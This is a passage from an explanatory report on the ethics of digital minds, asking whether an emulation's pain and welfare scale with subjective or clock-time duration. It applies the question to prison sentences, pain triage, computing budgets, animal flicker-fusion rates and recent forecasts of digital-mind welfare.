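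Part of the case is empirical. If all of experience had a single inner length, stretching it should affect every sense together. But when an unexpected sound seems to last longer than it does, a light flickering at the same time doesn't seem to flicker more slowly. A defender could say that each sense has its own inner length, but would then have to say how many inner lengths there are.

Lee also rejects attempts to define subjective duration by how much information passes through consciousness. Hearing picks up finer differences in time than vision does, but time doesn't pass more slowly in what we hear. Closing your eyes cuts off much information without making time speed up. The brain may well use the flow of information as a clock, but then the flow would cause our sense of duration rather than be that sense. Lee makes the same objection to Phillips, arguing that a busy stream of thought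 produces no feeling of duration unless something in the brain keeps track of it.

The remaining candidate is how long an experience seems in retrospect. Lee admits that this is a poor measure of how bad a pain was. The impression can change from one minute to the next, and someone disoriented by agony may have none. Shortening the impression after surgery would also be little comfort to a patient, just as erasing the memory would be.

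Lee's doubts apply to the kind of case Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, in which all of a brain's processing speeds up together. If Quickly and Slowly are both in steady pain for five minutes, Lee finds no relevant difference between the pains themselves, however much longer Slowly's may seem in retrospect. But this doesn't support measuring duration by clock time, because Lee's way of matching moments also makes the five-minute and fifteen-minute pains alike. Anyone who concludes from Lee's argument that Slowly's pain is no worse than Quickly's has to explain why fifteen minutes of pain are still worse than five.

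### Racing thoughts and a faster mind

Kalish accepts that subjective time depends on the speed of thought, but rejects the frame theory except where frames keep pace with thought. Suppose your frames sped up while the processes you use to hold a conversation kept their usual speed. If more frames meant more subjective time, you would experience the other person's answer before it came. The extra frames must therefore add only detail.

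Kalish disagrees with Mogensen about which thoughts to imagine speeding up. Most people who are asked to imagine thinking faster picture their mind racing, and they are right that a racing mind doesn't make a pain worse. But suppose someone speeds up your mental processes one at a time. At first your thoughts race. At some point the world around you seems to go into slow motion instead. Kalish says the speedup has then reached the thoughts that are you, the part of the mind that perceives. Mogensen's verdict covers only "non-perceptual" mental activity, so it leaves that part out.

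Kalish then proposes measuring welfare by how much of the subject it happens to. Let *E*(*t*) be how good or bad an experience is at clock time *t*, and let *T*(*t*) be how far the perceiving part of the mind has got by then. On the objective-duration view, the total is ∫*E*(*t*)d*t*. Kalish's total is

∫*E*(*t*)*T*′(*t*)d*t*,

where *T*′(*t*) is the speed of the perceiving part. For an emulation with a constant speed-up, *T*′ equals *r*, and the formula gives *r* times the clock-time total, as the subjective-duration view does.

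Mogensen replied to this by asking Kalish why we should identify with our thoughts and not our feelings. Kalish takes the point seriously, since a machine that thought but felt nothing would seem hollow. He answers that the amount of feeling may also depend on how fast the mind runs. If a brain runs twice as fast, it processes twice as much of a hormone per second. Nobody would measure the hormone by taking snapshots at regular intervals and adding up what was being processed in each, because the same quantity processed slowly would appear in more snapshots and count as more hormone. Kalish thinks that measuring feelings by the clock makes the same mistake. The comparison works only if feelings come in amounts, as hormones do, and not just in levels, as temperature does. Kalish recognises this difficulty and says he can "almost believe" his own answer.

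### When the pain speeds up too

In a car accident, thoughts speed up while the world moves at its usual speed. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's emulation, every process in the mind speeds up, including those that produce the pain. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which an emulation lives in a virtual world that speeds up with it.

| | Racing thoughts only | Emulation watching the ordinary world | Emulation in an equally fast virtual world |
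|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts relative to perceived events | Faster | Faster | Unchanged |
| Thoughts relative to the pain | Faster | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Pain processing per clock second | Unchanged | *r* times as much | *r* times as much |

Mogensen's verdict on the speed of thought applies to the first column. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would agree with it, because they denied that a stimulant that makes thoughts race changes the rate of subjective time. In the last column, the emulation's thoughts keep their usual pace relative to everything it perceives, so time should feel normal to it under Arstila and Phillips's theory, even at *r* = 1,000. This means *r* doesn't measure felt duration as they understand it, and a defender of the principle can grant that this kind of felt duration is unimportant.

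The frame theory comes closer, since a sped-up emulation with frames would go through *r* times as many of them per clock second. Mogensen's objection from continuous minds then applies, but only to someone who counts frames. Multiplying clock time by *r* also works for a continuous mind, so eight hours of pain at normal speed still count as 28,800 times as long as one second. But the defender lacks an explanation of why we should multiply by *r* at all.

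Mogensen can press that point with his replies to the Simone argument. He denies that indistinguishability or sameness of computation establishes the obvious explanation, which is that a mind has the same experiences at any speed, so they must be equally good or bad. In the online exchange about the two identical brains, he said that the rest of his paper might be read as arguing that there is no other reason to accept it.

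That reading goes beyond what the paper argues. Its arguments about felt duration concern what happens when thoughts speed up relative to perceived events, or when the number of frames increases. They don't address the claim that a pain is a process, and that running it faster fits more of the process into each second. Mogensen can fairly say that this claim needs a defence, but so does the objective-duration view. It implies that slowing a whole mind to half speed makes the same pain twice as bad, even though the pain would feel no different to the person having it.

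His own suggestion that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally may fit the case of the emulation best. In the working paper he says that whatever really makes longer pains worse might be shared by all experiences that involve the same computations, but not by all experiences of equal felt duration. A fast copy of a person would then suffer exactly as much as the original over the same stretch of life, as the principle implies. But that would be because the two share a computation, so we couldn't use the suggestion to compare a human with a fast mind of some other kind.

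## What each view implies in practice

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's questions about prison sentences and pain relief have different answers on the subjective-duration and objective-duration views, because the amount of suffering at stake depends on which view is right. But a prison sentence also affects other people, and some of its effects depend on objective time under either view.

### A four-year prison sentence

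The table converts a four-year sentence from each kind of year into the other.

| Speed-up factor | Four clock years, in subjective time | Four subjective years, in clock time |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1,000 | 4,000 years | about 35 hours |
| *r* = 1,000,000 | 4 million years | about two minutes |

On the subjective-duration view, an emulation running at *r* = 1,000 suffers a thousand times as much in four clock years of prison as a human does, if prison is equally unpleasant throughout, so the equivalent punishment would be four subjective years. On the objective-duration view, those four subjective years contain only as much suffering as 35 hours in a human prison. To make the emulation suffer as much as a human serving four years, the court would have to hold it for 4,000 subjective years. This is one of the view's hardest consequences to accept, although its defenders could oppose so long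 a sentence on other grounds, such as what the prisoner might have done with the time.

On either view, the speed of reform depends on the prisoner's own pace. People who change in prison do so by thinking, learning and practising, and an emulation does *r* times as much of this per clock hour. Time matters here only as a means to reform, so the principle doesn't apply, and a defender of objective duration can accept this. But the prison would have to respond fast enough to keep up. If a human counsellor pauses for one second before answering, an emulation at *r* = 1,000 waits about 17 subjective minutes.

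A prison sentence protects the public only for as long as it lasts in clock time. An emulation that serves four subjective years at *r* = 1,000 is released after a day and a half, and can then do 1,000 hours of planning in every clock hour. A court that wanted only protection could pause the program for four clock years, but the prisoner would neither suffer nor reform during that time. A human sentence can combine punishment, reform and protection in a single term because prisoner and public live at the same speed. For an emulation, a court might need to set a subjective term for punishment and reform, and a separate clock term for restrictions on what the emulation may do after release.

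In *Enhanced punishment*, a 2013 blog post, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered technology that would deliberately lengthen prison sentences. She was responding to the life sentences that a British court had just given the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a murdered four-year-old. Some readers thought she approved of the methods she described, and *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, a post on the same blog, interprets her that way. She later added a note saying that she does not advocate the methods.

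The Next Web (2018) describes two of the methods. One is a pill that alters a prisoner's perception of time, so that a single night seems like a very long sentence. The other is uploading, which would let criminals "serve a millennium of hard labor" between sunrise and sunset. At *r* = 1,000,000, a thousand subjective years take just under nine hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's distinction between a faster mind and a distorted sense of time separates the two methods. The uploaded prisoner lives through a thousand subjective years, whereas the pill leaves the brain running at about its usual speed. A court that counted subjective duration could not treat a night on the pill as a millennium served, even if the prisoner came out believing it. Either method would also release the offender within a day, which protects nobody unless the reform has worked.

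Legal scholars already disagree about whether punishment should depend on how the offender experiences it. In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009), Adam Kolber imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit equally serious crimes but differ in how much they suffer in prison. Retributivists hold that offenders should get what they deserve. Kolber argues that if equally serious crimes deserve equal suffering, retributivists must take this difference into account. Those who punish to deter crime must do so too, at least if we set aside the cost of tailoring sentences, because the sentence needed to deter someone depends on how much they dread prison.

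Simons (2009) replies to Kolber in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*. In *Bentham on Stilts*, Markel and Flanders (2010) grant that people experience punishment differently but deny that this is critical to how a liberal democracy should design or justify retributive institutions. A court could accept their argument and still not know how long to imprison an emulation. Sensitive and Insensitive lose the same amount of liberty, however differently they feel about it, but the amount an emulation loses is itself in dispute. Four clock years at *r* = 1,000 take away 4,000 subjective years in which it could have thought and acted. Someone who defines punishment as a loss of liberty, regardless of how it feels, may therefore have a reason to count subjective years.

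### Whose pain to relieve first

Suppose a doctor has two patients in lasting and equally intense pain, a human and an emulation with *r* = 1,000, and needs ten minutes to treat each. Treating the human first makes the emulation suffer for an extra 167 subjective hours, almost a week, while treating the emulation first makes the human suffer for an extra ten minutes. On the subjective-duration view, the doctor should clearly start with the emulation. On the objective-duration view, the second patient suffers for an extra ten minutes either way, so the order doesn't matter.

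The emulation has this priority only if its pain lasts. A headache of one subjective hour ends after 3.6 seconds of clock time, before a human could act. Treating the emulation first would then achieve nothing on either view. To relieve short pains in a fast mind, people would have to prepare in advance, for instance with a program that detects and treats pain as fast as the mind runs.

The emulation's operators could also change its speed, but whether this helps depends on what ends the pain. The table compares a steady pain that ends on its own after one subjective hour with one that lasts until help arrives, after one hour of clock time. It gives the total badness in hours of ordinary human pain.

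| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its course, subjective-duration view | 1 | 1 |
| Runs its course, objective-duration view | 1 | 0.001 |
| Lasts until help arrives, subjective-duration view | 1 | 1,000 |
| Lasts until help arrives, objective-duration view | 1 | 1 |

Someone who counts subjective duration will want to slow the emulation down while it waits for help, while someone who counts objective duration will want to speed it up through a pain that has to run its course. Neither measure does harm on the other view, so an operator who can't decide between the views can use both measures. Pausing the emulation until the treatment is ready also helps on both views, provided it feels nothing while paused.

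### Buying more life

Shulman and Bostrom treat speed as a way to become a super-beneficiary, but speed costs money. They expect a digital mind that spends its wealth on faster hardware to get far more subjective years per dollar than a human usually can. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that a mind would need close to twice the hardware budget to run twice as fast, up to speeds well above the human one. Further gains would become more expensive as the hardware approached the limits of technology.

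Speeding up a digital mind would give extra life to a mind that already exists. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this matters on person-affecting views in population ethics, which roughly hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Someone with such a view may see no benefit in creating another happy mind but can see a benefit in speeding up an existing one.

For everyone else, speed may matter less than it seems to. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for treating the prospect of very many digital minds as evidence that each one will use resources efficiently. The distinction between number and efficiency also matters for speed. If the computing a mind needs rises in proportion to its speed, a given amount of computing produces no more subjective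 life in one fast mind than in many slow minds combined.

The following calculation is this report's own, since Shulman and Bostrom do not work out how the rival views of duration would divide a fixed amount of computing. Let one unit of computing run one mind at human speed, and let the computing a mind needs be exactly proportional to its speed. A budget of 1,000 units can then run *n* minds at *r* times human speed as long as *n* × *r* = 1,000. Suppose every mind is equally happy at all times, and a year of this happiness is worth 1. One clock year then produces the following totals.

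| Minds | Speed (*r*) | Total, subjective-duration view | Total, objective-duration view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

On the subjective-duration view, only the amount of computing matters. On the objective-duration view, an operator can multiply total welfare by a thousand by slowing every mind to a thousandth of its speed and running a thousand times as many. Each slowed mind would take almost three clock years to live through one subjective day. If the minds were in pain, the same change would multiply total suffering by a thousand.

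Memory limits the effect, because a mind takes up storage however slowly it runs. If storing one mind takes *m* units, the budget supports 1,000/(*r* + *m*) minds. The objective-duration total equals the number of minds, so it cannot exceed 1,000/*m*. With *m* = 0.1, for illustration, that ceiling is 10,000, and the number of slow minds falls from a million to about 9,900. The subjective-duration total is 1,000*r*/(*r* + *m*), which rises with speed from about 10 at *r* = 0.001 to 909 at *r* = 1 and almost 1,000 at *r* = 1,000. Because of storage, someone who counts subjective duration has a reason to avoid very slow minds, but only a slight reason to go beyond human speed.

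The multiplication also depends on how engineers slow the minds down. They could have one fast processor run a thousand minds in turn, so that each mind is idle 99.9% of the time. If an emulation is conscious only while the processor is working on it, the thousand minds together have one year of experience per clock year, and the objective-duration total stays at 1. It reaches 1,000 only if each mind has its own slow circuits that work continuously. On the objective-duration view, then, the two machines differ greatly in value even though they run the same thousand lives over the same year. Defenders of the view could reply that the machine with separate circuits really does contain more experience, but they would need a reason that doesn't assume clock time is the measure.

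### If welfare is getting what one wants

All these totals assume that welfare depends on how experiences feel. St. Jules noted that if welfare instead consists in getting what one wants, as preference theories hold, running faster may not multiply it. If a fast person and a slow one both want less suffering in the world, and suffering falls, both get what they want to the same degree. The fast person has more subjective time to appreciate the result, but on a preference theory that appreciation doesn't itself add to welfare.

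Speed can still matter indirectly on preference theories, because someone may want a long life as measured from the inside, and a fast mind may form and fulfil more wishes in a year than a slow one. But Shulman and Bostrom suggest two other ways for a digital mind to become a super-beneficiary on these theories, neither of which requires fast hardware. Designers could give it wishes that are trivial to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist, or perhaps wishes of superhuman strength.

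### Animals and uncertain views

Animals probably differ in subjective speed far less than digital minds could, if they differ at all. One proposed indicator is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. It is about 60 flashes per second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher and 15 for the leatherback turtle. If we used the ratio to the human figure as the speed-up factor *r*, it would be about 2.4 for the flycatcher and 0.25 for the turtle. But flicker fusion measures how finely an animal's vision divides up time, and Lee's comparison of hearing with vision suggests that finer resolution need not make time pass more slowly. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, which studies animal welfare among other topics, have nevertheless used these frequencies to help set the weights they give to different animals.

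Schukraft put the probability that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in a morally relevant way at 70%. Mogensen puts it at 10 to 30%, though he says his estimate is neither stable nor especially well considered. He doubts that a difference in rates would matter morally, but is no more sceptical than Schukraft that the rates differ. If both were 80% confident that the rates differ, Schukraft would have to be about 88% confident that such a difference would matter morally, and Mogensen only about 13 to 38%. Mogensen concludes that we should give less weight than we might have to small, fast animals such as the flycatcher, more to slow ones such as the turtle, and much less to fast digital minds.

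How much less is hard to say, because a probability doesn't translate directly into a weight. Suppose someone is 10% confident in the subjective-duration view and 90% confident in the objective-duration view. Measured in seconds of human pain, one clock second of an emulation's pain at *r* = 1,000 has an expected badness of

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9.

But we could just as well take the emulation's second as the unit. The human's second then has an expected badness of 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.9, which makes the emulation's pain only 1.1 times as bad. The same beliefs give answers that differ by a factor of about 90, depending on which pain we hold fixed. Anyone who sets priorities by averaging over the two views first has to justify a choice of unit.

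### Speed in recent forecasts

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in February and March 2025. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital minds' welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare ten years later. The median answer was 7.5% and the mean 23.1%, but the most common answer was 0%. Doubters thought that ten years was too short to build such minds or that nobody would have a commercial reason to build them, and some questioned whether the comparison with humans made sense. Those who expected a larger share mentioned "accelerated experience", in which feelings of ordinary intensity run on faster hardware.

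On another question, about how quickly digital minds' total capacity for welfare would grow, Caviola and Saad report the objection that faster experience adds nothing if welfare scales with objective duration. They define welfare capacity as the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a morally significant way, which doesn't settle whether subjective or objective duration matters. An emulation with ordinary human feelings at *r* = 2,000 would count as a super-beneficiary on the subjective-duration view but not on the objective-duration view. A respondent who held the objective-duration view could therefore have answered 0% while fully expecting such minds to exist.

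*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for Rethink Priorities, mainly counts individuals. It includes AI systems with enough observable traits, such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, to be natural candidates for moral consideration. Shiller accounts for speed by estimating how much each kind of system runs. The report assumes 24 subjective hours a day for a virtual employee and ten subjective years per calendar year for a virtual researcher. It assumes only six hours a week for a virtual friend, which has no obvious reason to spend much more subjective time on a conversation than the human does.

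To compare the importance of these groups, Shiller multiplies each group's size by its running time and by a score for how mindlike its members are. Employees and researchers have the same score, so if running time means subjective time, one researcher counts as much as ten employees. On the objective-duration view, one researcher would count as much as one employee, because both run around the clock.

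Shiller also estimates how many digital minds the world's computers could support, by dividing the available computing power by the amount needed for one subjective second. In one illustration for 2050, digital minds get 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations per second. At 10¹⁵ operations per subjective second, one of Shiller's benchmarks for a human brain, that is enough for 20 million minds at human speed, or 20,000 minds at *r* = 1,000 with the same total subjective time. Someone who counts subjective duration can therefore use the 20 million as a measure of how much experience is possible, however fast the minds run, while someone who counts objective duration also needs to know their speed. For researchers, Shiller assumes ten subjective years per year, so the two views differ by a factor of ten, far less than at the speeds of thousands or millions that Shulman and Bostrom discuss.
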